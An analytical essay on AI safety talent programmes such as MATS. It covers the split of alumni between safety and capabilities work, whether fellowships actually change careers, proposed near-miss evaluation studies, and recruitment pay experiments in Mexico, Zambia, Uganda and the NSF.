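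Take 90 alumni who split eight to one, so that 80 work on safety and 10 on capabilities. If one safety researcher offsets k capabilities researchers, the net gain, measured in safety researchers, is

80 − 10/k.

| Capabilities researchers offset by one safety researcher (k) | Loss from the 10 in capabilities | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Kidd's later estimate) | 0.1 | 79.9 |
| 10 (top of Kidd's 2023 range) | 1 | 79 |
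| 5 (bottom of Kidd's 2023 range) | 2 | 78 |
| 1 (equal and opposite effects) | 10 | 70 |
| 1/8 (break-even) | 80 | 0 |

All of Kidd's estimates imply that the programme would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more damage than about eight safety researchers could repair. Critics have mostly objected to the calculation's inputs rather than offering their own ratio.

One objection is that not everybody on a lab's safety team should count as a safety researcher. Suppose that 30 of the 80 do work that mainly makes products better. The split is then 50 safety researchers to 40 capabilities researchers, and the programme does net harm if one capabilities researcher does more damage than 1.25 safety researchers can repair. Someone who thinks the two kinds of work have roughly equal and opposite effects would still count a net gain, but of only 10 researchers.

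Another problem is that the ratios describe typical researchers, and a few people matter far more. One commenter helped with workshops from 2018 to 2020 that were meant to recruit people to safety research. The clearest effect on any participant was that one left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get talented people thinking about AI risk, and that if those companies count, such efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Defenders replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it with making the danger widely known.

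Kidd's supporters sometimes point out that capabilities research is so much larger that a few extra people hardly change it. In one commenter's invented example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. If dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years to build and making it safe takes 12,000, the dangerous system arrives after 9.5 years instead of 10, but the safety work takes 8 years instead of 12. However, this assumes that 1,500 people finish safety research faster than 1,000. If progress depends on a few people thinking through problems in order, the safety work still takes 12 years, and the dangerous system arrives half a year earlier because of MATS.

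The eight-to-one ratio is also down from 35 to one in an earlier MATS survey, which found 49% of alumni working or interning on alignment and 1.4% on capabilities. The surveys may have reached different people, and alumni have had more time to change jobs. But Habryka would also expect the ratio to fall if later fellows cared less about safety. Kidd argued in 2023 that most fellows were already heading for careers in machine learning. If so, many of those now working on capabilities would have done so without MATS.

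### Bengio's call to leave the labs

Kidd treats a safety job at a frontier lab as a good result for a fellow. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind today's AI, thinks people with such jobs should consider leaving them. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers who had trained with him or on his work. He wrote that the labs' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to release.

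Bengio said he was not judging those who stay, and accepted that they have real reasons, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he said he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asked them to consider whether they were doing the same. The next month, after Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires, he told CBS News that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. He has a stake in this, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers.

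Some researchers had already left the labs before Douglas wrote. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described moving to METR because competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If enough respected researchers did the same, a lab job might stop being the natural prize at the end of a fellowship. Douglas argues that status in the field currently mostly favours lab jobs, and that junior safety researchers hesitate to criticise the labs.

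In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) makes a detailed case for staying at AI companies, although he is an outsider. He would prefer a global pause but thinks it may not happen. In that case, he argues, the best hope is for safety-minded companies to build a lead over their competitors and then use it to do alignment research with the most advanced models available. Those companies will need good alignment teams by then, so the plan fails if the people who care most have left and the race continues without them.

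Some safety jobs exist only inside a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character, which nobody could do from a nonprofit. The case for staying is weakest on whether a company would really stop and use up its lead, and whether a few months would be enough. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes an exchange in which Alexander gave a very well-executed version of the plan at least a 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to solve alignment. The same article argues that people who resign and raise the alarm obviously do some good, and that "someone else will do it anyway" is a poor excuse for helping to build something that might kill everyone.

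People who plan to stay also answer that they can use their position to resist. According to *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, some of them are looking at ways to organise. Top AI researchers are so hard to replace that a company would have to listen if a dozen threatened to walk out. Organised staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could also agree not to build a design whose reasoning was harder to monitor, so that neither company need fear the other would build it first.

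This is probably the best reply to Bengio, since it doesn't rely on executives' goodwill. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin also believes that the companies fear losing staff who conclude that they are working for the bad guys. But the threat to quit works only if staff would carry it out, and some would lose valuable shares. People who took a safety job mainly for its pay and prestige are the least likely to quit, so the case for staying is weaker if Habryka is right about whom the field now attracts.

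## Whether fellowships change careers

AI safety fellowships advertise that most of their alumni go on to work in the field. The figure is 90% for LASR Labs, 70% for the Talos Fellowship and about 80% for MATS, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. MATS also says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. None of the three has published what happened to similar applicants it rejected, so outsiders can't tell how many of the alumni would be working in safety without the fellowship.

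### An audit of 17 programmes

Funders have put at least $70 million into programmes that train people for AI safety. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) examined how 17 of them evaluate themselves, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. Thomas-Walters used AI for the first search, then checked every figure against the programme's own page.

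| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Chose their outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind their results | 2 |
| Published caveats beside their main figure | 2 |

The programmes that discuss their counterfactual effect rely on participants' self-reports. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 programmes that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

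Thomas-Walters concluded that the programmes with the most money shared the fewest details. Ryan Kidd of MATS pointed out in reply that MATS has the most money of all and publishes a lot. He also said that AI Safety Camp had probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to commission one. His explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because it means funders have been willing to pay without seeing a comparison group.

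Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The audit therefore covers what outsiders can check, and funders may know more. But a grantmaker mainly has to decide which available grant is best, which it can do without measuring how much a fellowship changed anyone's career.

MATS accepts part of the criticism. In September 2026 it described its understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be" and advertised for an analyst, at $140,000 to $185,000 a year, to improve it (MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026)). The analyst will estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor, and MATS wants those estimates to be counterfactual. Another programme, ML4Good, published its impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

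### Why a high placement rate can mislead

A high placement rate may mostly reflect whom a programme admits. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because the subject already interests them. AI Safety Camp's outside assessors made the same point about the camp's results.

A fellowship may get someone a job and still add nothing to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If 80 of 100 fellows get safety jobs, and 50 of them would have got such jobs anyway, the programme changed 30 careers. If employers could have filled 24 of those 30 jobs with equally good people, the field gained only six researchers, and 24 other people missed out on jobs that went to fellows.

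A funder should care most about the six, but an ambitious applicant will care about the 30. A fellowship can be a very valuable credential for its holders while adding little to the amount of safety research.

None of the 17 programmes has published anything on whom employers would otherwise have hired. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

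### What MATS alumni say

About 46% of MATS alumni answered a survey that MATS ran around 2024. Of those who replied, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" means 75%, the publication could have depended on MATS for between 20% and 59% of respondents, depending on how many chose each word.

In the same survey, 30% of the alumni who replied said they would have taken part without a stipend, close to the 35% that Rocket and colleagues reported. Thomas-Walters thought it might be the most important number MATS had published, because people who would do the work unpaid are the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway. More than half of alumni didn't reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the nonrespondents would have taken part unpaid, to 68%, if all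 of them would have.

The stipend was clearly not what attracted the 30%. It mattered to the others, though many of them may have been unable to go three months without an income. But willingness to work unpaid doesn't prove concern about AI risk, because a careerist might do it too. If they thought MATS would raise their chance of getting a $350,000 job instead of a $200,000 one by ten percentage points, they would expect to recover the forgone $15,000 summer stipend within a year.

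MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, this time asking how the programme had helped them, and received 123 responses.

| How MATS helped | Responses |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills were the most common single answer from alumni, although MATS wrote in its summary that they came up less often than connections and credentials. The résumé and the reference together received 51 responses. Both help a fellow by signaling something to employers, so alumni seem to value MATS at least as much for that signal as for what it teaches.

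This is the most direct evidence that MATS works as a credential, but it is only alumni's opinion. A fellow may remember that the name impressed an interviewer without knowing whether it changed the outcome. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact, since successful alumni were more likely to reply. The survey's employment figures are best ignored, because they appear to show almost everyone in some cohorts working at both an AI safety organisation and a frontier lab.

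### Speed and screening

Kidd's main reply to Thomas-Walters was that MATS exists to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. In the older survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, thought MATS had probably sped up Timaeus's research agenda by more than a year. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, said Apollo would not exist without MATS.

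Helping people start safety careers sooner is valuable if dangerous AI is only a few years away. If 100 fellows each start a safety job six months early, the field gains 50 person-years of work, even if all of them would have entered it eventually. But measuring this effect requires a comparison group, just as measuring placement does. Thomas-Walters noted that speed may be easier to study, since the time it takes to get a first job is on record for both fellows and rejected applicants.

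Another commenter argued that fellowships save employers the trouble of assessing applicants themselves. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Part of the saving is a loss to applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship, because employers may overlook them.

### Why MATS does not choose fellows by lottery

A lottery would be the most reliable way to measure a fellowship's effect. One commenter suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for a single round, then compare those admitted with those turned away, perhaps for three to five years. Kidd objected that mentors would not accept this, and that MATS cannot make them work with someone they don't want because they are volunteers. He also thought that a weaker cohort could do serious harm with so little time left before human-level AI, and that a fellowship's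 most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

The point about mentors is convincing if the lottery includes people they would have turned down, but weaker for people they have already approved. In summer 2026, mentors ranked three applicants for every two offers, so a mentor with two places and three acceptable candidates could have given one place to the first choice and drawn lots between the other two for the second.

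One participant proposed giving the losers a certificate showing that MATS had selected them but they had lost the draw. The certificate was meant to make the lottery fairer, but it would also help separate the effect of the credential from that of the training. If employers valued the certificate as much as the fellowship, any remaining difference between winners and losers would come from what fellows learned and whom they met.

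### The proposed near-miss study

Thomas-Walters proposed a study that needs no lottery, because the programmes already have the records of people they narrowly rejected. With some additions from commenters, it would work like this:

1. The programme decides what counts as success before anyone looks at the data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. The programme posts the definition and the planned analysis in public.
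2. It gets past applicants' consent, or documents a legal basis for using their applications in this way, and replaces their names with codes.
3. It takes everyone's application score and marks the cutoff for admission.
4. Researchers find out what people on both sides of the cutoff are doing, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings. The person who classifies each career should not know who got in, so someone else first has to remove the fellowship from the profiles.
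5. Researchers plot success against application score and measure any jump at the cutoff.

A regression discontinuity design compares applicants who scored just above a fellowship's cutoff with those who scored just below it. Better applicants usually do better later, so success should rise gradually with the score. If, for example, 55% of people just below the cutoff work in safety and 70% of people just above it do, a gradual rise can't explain the 15-point jump, and the fellowship probably caused most of it.

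Without the public plan in the first step, a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was favourable. One commenter thought MATS could run the study immediately by giving its applicant data to an AI model.

The design also depends on near-miss applicants being about as good as the people just above them. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's first impressions and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, collected by the forum writer LawrenceC. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. If those changes follow a bell curve, someone who starts one point behind a colleague will end up ahead about 30% of the time. One of the two best performers had originally seemed below average.

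MATS would have to adapt the design because its streams have no common cutoff. Researchers would need to compare each stream's last people to receive offers with the first people on its waiting list. At ML4Good, the number of places can depend on how many applicants meet a fixed standard, so the sixteenth-best applicant might miss out because of a real weakness. However, a staff member there expected little difference between the fifteenth and the sixteenth.

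Near-miss applicants may also join another fellowship, in which case the study would compare MATS with the next best programme. That comparison would help an applicant choosing between them, but it would understate the effect of fellowships as a group. If Astra and MATS each raised the chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, and everyone MATS narrowly rejected went to Astra, MATS would seem to have no effect.

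### How many applicants the study would need

In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on the waiting list. Whether a study of these 189 people could find an effect depends on how much the two groups would differ by chance. Researchers usually want an 80% probability of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is then roughly

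d = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and p is the share who would succeed without the fellowship. If half would end up in safety anyway, p is 0.5 and

d = 2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/126 + 1/63)) = 0.22.

The study would be likely to show a statistically significant difference only if MATS raised the share working in safety from 50% to at least 72%. If MATS raised it to 60%, the chance of a significant result would be only about one in four.

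| Applicants compared | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|
| One cohort: 63 lowest-ranked offers and 63 waitlisted | 25 percentage points |
| One cohort: all 126 offers and 63 waitlisted | 22 points |
| Five cohorts: 630 offers and 315 waitlisted | 10 points |
| Nineteen cohorts: 2,394 offers and 1,197 waitlisted | 5 points |

Using all 126 offers makes the study more sensitive but less fair, because it includes outstanding applicants unlike anyone on the waiting list. The researchers should also count people who declined their offers. Those who turn MATS down often have better options, so leaving them out would bring back the differences that the study is meant to remove.

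At its new rate of three cohorts a year, MATS would need less than two years to run five cohorts of this size, plus another 18 months to see how the last group's careers develop. It could get an answer sooner by including older cohorts or sharing data with other programmes. Thomas-Walters prefers to combine data across programmes, although the resulting average might hide one very good fellowship among several useless ones.

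A near-miss study measures the effect only on people close to the cutoff, however large the study is. The ML4Good staff member said that its courses exist mostly for the best three participants out of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 put together. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without a course, so the programme may make more difference to weaker participants. Neither had data on this. A near-miss study would help a funder decide whether to pay for 130 places instead of 120, but if most of the benefit goes to a few exceptional fellows, it could not show whether the programme should exist.

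### What happened to scientists who narrowly missed a grant

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed young scientists in the Netherlands who had applied for an early-career grant of €250,000, which resembles a fellowship. Review panels scored the applicants, and everyone above a fixed cutoff got the money. The study compared the two people just above each cutoff with the two just below it.

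| Later career | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Eight years later, the narrow winners had also received more than twice as much money from other grants as those who had just missed, a difference of about €180,000. The early grant changed careers as a credential would, without a detectable increase in publications or citations.

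Part of the effect arose because people who had just missed the first grant often did not apply for the mid-career grant, even though they had stayed in academia. Among those who did apply, 25% succeeded, compared with 44% of applicants who had just won the first grant. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won the later grant instead of 10%. The rest of the gap could come from reviewers' respect for the earlier award, or from the time and money winners had to prepare a better proposal. Bol and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

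A larger study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), covering about 110,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, found a smaller effect. Early winners were more likely to win again across several funders and countries, according to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. Overall, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of early losers. But among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the researchers put the effect of early funding at about three percentage points. Most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants, so a funder that compared its winners with everyone it had rejected would have overstated the effect of its funding almost fourfold.

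In the larger study, winners did better mainly because they applied again more often. Reviewers did not give them higher scores. If fellowships work the same way, they may change careers more by discouraging rejected applicants than by impressing employers. As an inexpensive remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

The comparison with fellowships is only approximate. A €250,000 grant funds years of work, while MATS lasts three months and provides a mentor, from whom fellows may learn more than they would from receiving a grant. Academic panels often have little except past achievements to judge applicants by, whereas many AI employers set their own tests and can ignore a credential when an applicant performs badly. The Dutch study shows that narrowly winning a grant can matter for more than a decade, but a fellowship's effect could easily be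 larger or smaller.

### How 2,000 fellows a year affect the credential

Weronika Żurek estimates, in a figure cited by Thomas-Walters, that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is four to six times the 446 fellows MATS trained in its first four years. The actual number of people is probably somewhat lower, because some take part in more than one programme.

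A fellowship can remain hard to enter while former fellows become common. If applications and places both double, the acceptance rate stays the same, and the new fellows may be as good as the old ones. Having been a fellow is then as good a sign of ability as before, but it does less to distinguish one job applicant from another. An employer with 200 applicants can interview all the former fellows if there are ten of them, but needs another way to choose if there are 80.

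An employer will probably look at which fellowship each applicant held, who the mentor was and what the fellow produced. As the number of fellows grows, the best-known programmes could therefore become more prestigious, while a place on a lesser-known one could become something employers expect. Applicants would still have to spend several months on a fellowship because not having one would count against them, as with the uninformative education requirement in Spence's model.

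Whether fellowships change careers depends largely on how many jobs there are. Żurek's review found that the field has many routes for training junior researchers but too few senior mentors, experienced operations managers, grantmakers and people who can build up the field. If junior posts are already easy to fill, more fellowships will mostly change who gets those posts. Thomas-Walters suggested checking how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail, and asked organisations to share their hiring records.

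## What recruitment experiments in other professions show

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varied the pay or selectivity of AI safety jobs, but economists have run similar experiments while recruiting for public service and health jobs in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda. An employer that pays more usually differs from its competitors in other ways too. But if a higher salary is advertised in randomly chosen towns, the salary is the most likely reason for any consistent difference between applicants from those towns and applicants from the others.

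### Higher salaries in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 people to work in some of its poorest and most violent municipalities, where they would find out what residents needed and report it to the federal government. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied an experiment within this recruitment drive that randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites to offer either 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) or 3,750. Then 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that assessed their reasoning, personality and motivation.

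The higher salary attracted more capable applicants. Applicants at the lower-paying sites had earned about 3,480 pesos a month in their previous jobs, and those at the higher-paying sites had earned about 820 pesos more. Applicants at the higher-paying sites also solved, on average, half a puzzle more in a 12-puzzle reasoning test. Their public service motivation, which the exam measured by asking about traits such as compassion and self-sacrifice, was slightly higher too, by 0.09 points on an index with a standard deviation of 0.72.

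Applicants' past behavior is less reassuring. About 60% of applicants at the lower-paying sites said they had done charity work in the past year, compared with about 50% at the higher-paying sites. Rates of volunteering hardly differed. The experiment covered only recruitment, so it can't show whether the higher salary led to better work.

The higher salary did help to fill the jobs. About 43% of people selected for a job at the lower salary took it, and the higher salary raised this by 15 percentage points. The difference was largest for inconvenient jobs. Among people recruiters reached whose job was more than 200 kilometres from home, about 25% accepted at the lower salary and about 80% at the higher one. Many people who had wanted the job enough to sit the exam therefore turned it down because of the low pay.

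Dal Bó and colleagues argue that the effect of pay on applicants' motivation depends on how ability and concern for public service are related in the population. If able people tend to care more about public service, a higher salary attracts applicants who are more able and more motivated, but if the two traits are unrelated, it lowers applicants' average motivation. Nobody has measured how they are related among people who might go into AI safety.

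### Career prospects in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's health ministry created a job visiting rural households and referring patients to clinics. Officials feared that the prospect of a government career would attract people with little attachment to their communities. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this by randomly assigning 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters, neither of which mentioned pay. One poster invited people to serve their community, while the other invited them to "boost your career" and listed better jobs they might later get, such as nurse.

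All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. Everyone now had the same incentives, so later differences in their work should come mainly from who had applied.

The researchers interviewed 1,585 applicants. Those who had seen the career poster had better exam results, and 25% of them hoped for a higher-ranking health job, compared with 19% of the others. They scored lower on prosocial motivation (concern for the people they would serve), but the difference, 2.34 against 2.51, could easily be chance. Among the best-qualified applicants, the two groups were equally motivated. Selection panels mostly chose from these applicants, and the recruits from both kinds of district had the same average motivation score, 2.55.

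Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits over 18 months, or about 94 more each, and their visits were no shorter. They held nearly twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was about five percentage points below the 21% in the other areas, but this estimate is less certain than the one for visits.

The ambitious recruits were no more likely to leave in the first 18 months. By 2019, only five of the 307 people who started work had applied for training that would lead to a higher-level job. Any who became nurses would still have treated Zambian patients, which the health ministry also wanted. An ambitious AI safety fellow might instead move into capabilities research, so ambition could cause harm there that it could not cause in this experiment.

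### Why the ablest applicants can stay committed

Ashraf and colleagues explain their result by what applicants could earn elsewhere. Very able people usually have better-paid options, so those who apply for a modestly paid public job probably care about the work. Less able people may apply because it is the best job they can get.

In an invented example, people of low, medium and high ability could earn $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000 a year elsewhere. At each level, 100 committed people would give up as much as $150,000 a year to do the work, while 100 indifferent people go wherever the pay is highest. The employer has 100 places and hires the most able applicants.

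| Salary | Applicants | Committed share of applicants | Ability of those hired | Committed share of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 300 | 67% | Medium | 100% |
| $220,000 | 500 | 60% | High | 100% |
| $320,000 | 600 | 50% | High | 50% |

Raising the salary from $120,000 to $220,000 makes the average applicant less committed, but the people the employer recruits are more capable and all still committed. At $320,000, even the most capable people no longer give anything up by taking the job. The recruits are no more capable than at $220,000, and half of them are now indifferent.

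The result in Zambia therefore depends on the job paying able people less than they could earn elsewhere. Ashraf and colleagues consider this the most important condition for finding a similar effect in another setting. Applicants must also know that the job does some good, and the panel must be able to identify the most able applicants. If the employer in the example chose at random, its recruits would on average be only as committed as its applicants.

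### What higher pay implied in Uganda

BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women in rural Uganda to give health advice, check on pregnant women and sell goods such as soap and salt. BRAC paid them no wage, but they kept a margin on their sales, so their earnings varied widely. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, used this variation to change what candidates expected to earn without changing the job.

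A recruitment experiment in Uganda randomly assigned each village one of three leaflets to show candidates. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, one leaflet advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month ($59), another up to 30,000 ($9), and the third at least 7,000 ($2). According to a summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, the experiment covered 4,863 women in 315 microfinance groups, and higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants.

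But the highest figure discouraged the applicants BRAC most wanted. In an earlier version of the study (Deserranno 2015, in *Essays in Development Economics*), women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure rather than the lowest, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely. Applicants' education did not differ between the two figures, so BRAC got no obvious gain in ability to make up for the loss.

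The women BRAC chose differed in the same way. When the researcher invited them to donate privately to a public health charity, recruits who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest.

A separate experiment, in which another 6,845 women read the same leaflets, suggests why. Half of them answered questions about the job. Of those who saw the lowest pay figure, 40% thought that health promoters worked mainly for private goals such as earning money. The share was seven percentage points higher among those who saw the highest figure. Some committed women probably stayed away because they concluded that the job did less good, even though they would have welcomed the money.

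This can undo the sorting that worked in Zambia. In the invented example, suppose the raise from $120,000 to $220,000 also convinced committed people that the job was no more useful than any other. They would then apply only if the job paid more than their alternatives. Nobody of high ability would apply. The employer would still hire people of medium ability, but only half of them would be committed.

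Recruits who had seen the highest figure were also 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years. Some were probably disappointed to earn no more than anyone else. The gap shrank by 40% once Deserranno accounted for differences in prosocial motivation, so a large part of it may have come from hiring less motivated people. The more motivated recruits also did more work. J-PAL reports that BRAC responded by presenting the job more as volunteering and playing down the money.

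### Stipends and places at the NSF

The NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship is a closer comparison for PhD awards in AI safety, though the evidence comes from changes over time, not an experiment. *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (Freeman, Chang and Chiang, 2009) uses records of more than 200,000 applicants between 1952 and 2004. When the stipend rose by 10% relative to what young graduates earned, applications rose by 8% to 10%, and the number of applicants scoring at least 770 out of 800 on the quantitative part of the standard graduate entrance exam rose by 12%.

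Higher stipends therefore attracted strong students as well as weaker ones, and the panels could pick better winners. The improvement was small. A 10% higher stipend raised winners' average scores by about three points on each part of the exam but did not change their undergraduate grades. The study adjusted for unemployment and for long-run trends in each field, but other changes could still explain part of the pattern. It also did not measure why students wanted to do science.

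The NSF's records also allow a rough test of whether scarcity attracts applicants. Applications rose by about 3.5% after the number of awards per science graduate rose by 10%, though adding places should have made the award less attractive if students wanted it because it was hard to get. A few extra places would hardly damage a reputation built over decades, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a lasting change in selectivity. But the fellowship became the leading American award for science students while accepting 13.5% of applicants on average, and it now makes about 2,000 awards a year from nearly 14,000 applications, a rate of about 14%. An award evidently doesn't need an acceptance rate as low as MATS's 5.7% to be prestigious.

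Freeman and colleagues also estimated what the NSF could have done with an extra $10 million a year in 2004:

- It could have made 333 more awards, on top of 1,020. The extra winners would have scored 5 points lower than the others on the quantitative exam and 29 points lower on the verbal one.
- It could have raised stipends by 33%, which would have raised winners' average scores by about 8 and 10 points.

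Scores among all applicants had a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the quantitative differences are tiny. A funder that mainly wants more capable researchers would probably do better to add places. MATS did this when it cut its stipend to pay for more fellows.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | What changed | Ability of applicants | Motivation of applicants | Motivation of those hired |
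|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Salary one-third higher | Higher | Slightly higher on a questionnaire, but less charity work | Not compared |
| Zambia | Career prospects instead of community service on the poster | Higher | Possibly lower on average, but equal among the best qualified | Equal |
| Uganda | Much higher advertised earnings | No difference in education | Lower | Lower |
| NSF | Stipend rose and fell over time | Higher | Not measured | Not measured |

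In Mexico and Zambia, candidates could see that the government was offering a public service job. In the Ugandan villages, both BRAC and the job were new, and the work combined health care with selling. Candidates had to guess which part mattered more, and the earnings figure was one of their few clues. Deserranno expects higher pay to put off committed people only when they don't know the job well.

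The experiments also differed in how much they varied pay and how prominently they advertised it. The Mexican salary rose by a third, from about the 65th percentile of local wages to the 80th. The highest pay figure in Uganda was nearly 29 times the lowest. The Zambian posters left out pay, so ambitious applicants were responding to the chance of promotion.

Finally, Zambia had 7.4 applications for every job, so the panels had plenty of choice. In Uganda, BRAC had only two or three applicants for each vacancy. If the most committed woman in a village didn't apply, BRAC often had nobody as committed to choose instead.

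### Lab salaries

A job advertisement for a frontier lab's safety team has some of the features that put off volunteers in Uganda. It lists a very large salary, and the job may combine reducing danger with improving a product. A student who knows little about the lab could take the salary as evidence that the work is mostly commercial.

But the student could also take the salary as a sign that the lab values the work, since people in San Francisco may be less likely than Ugandan villagers to associate useful work with low pay. People who already follow AI safety closely probably learn little about the work from the salary, so the effect should be strongest among newcomers.

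Lab salaries also weaken the sorting that worked in Zambia. Anthropic pays alignment researchers more than most good programmers could earn elsewhere, so taking the alignment job means giving up pay mainly for the few who could get its better-paid reinforcement learning job. If Anthropic paid both jobs equally, those few wouldn't give up anything either, as at the highest salary in the invented example. Equal pay could therefore help the lab recruit more capable safety researchers but make it harder to tell which of them care about safety.

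Even a researcher who accepts less money may have reasons other than concern about danger. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the different job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received. The same person tended to get lower salary offers from employers that let their scientists pursue and publish their own research. A comparison between different people could miss this trade-off, because the best scientists may get both more freedom and more money. If AI researchers are similar, some would take a lower salary for an alignment job simply because it lets them publish or work on interesting problems.

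### Fellowship stipends

The MATS stipend is closer to the Zambian case. It is well below what a strong engineer could earn, and much of the reward is the job that may follow. Every applicant also hears that the work is meant to reduce the dangers of AI. If applicants considered only the stipend, the most able should be highly committed.

However, the later reward is much larger in AI safety than in Zambia. An entry-level nurse there earned $530 a month, less than twice the $290 paid to the new health workers. An alignment researcher at the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range earns more than five times the annual equivalent of the MATS stipend. Habryka's worry that careerists use MATS to reach such jobs is therefore more plausible than the Zambian results alone would suggest.

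MATS has far more applicants per place than the Zambian ministry did, but its scores barely distinguish between the top applicants. If MATS picks almost at random among several hundred capable people, the average commitment of that group matters more than the commitment of its most able members. Anthropic's fellowship should sort applicants by commitment even less, because it pays much more.

The NSF results apply best to PhD fellowships, because students on those awards also choose several years of modest pay over a job. The results suggest that a fellowship will attract fewer strong students if its stipend falls behind ordinary university funding, as may have happened to awards that stayed at $40,000 for years.

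### What would be different in AI safety

In Zambia, more than half of the people qualified for the job were doing no paid work. Many AI researchers can choose among several employers, so the same change in pay could have a much smaller or larger effect on who applies. The experiments also measured concern for neighbours or the public, but someone can care a great deal about other people and still think that AI is not very dangerous.

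The quality of safety research is also harder to check. A health ministry can count household visits and weigh children. A safety researcher who doesn't care about the danger might produce papers that look good but don't reduce it, and the employer might not find out for years. An able, ambitious recruit is less risky to hire when the employer can see whether the work succeeds.

A fellowship could run its own version of the Zambian experiment by randomly assigning universities to receive an advertisement about either alumni's jobs at frontier labs or the dangers the research is meant to reduce. It could then compare applicants' ability, their later research and whether they stayed in safety work when a capabilities job paid more. The main difficulty would be keeping each group from learning what the other was told. The Zambian districts were far apart, but applicants for AI safety fellowships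 read many of the same websites, and most already know what the labs pay.
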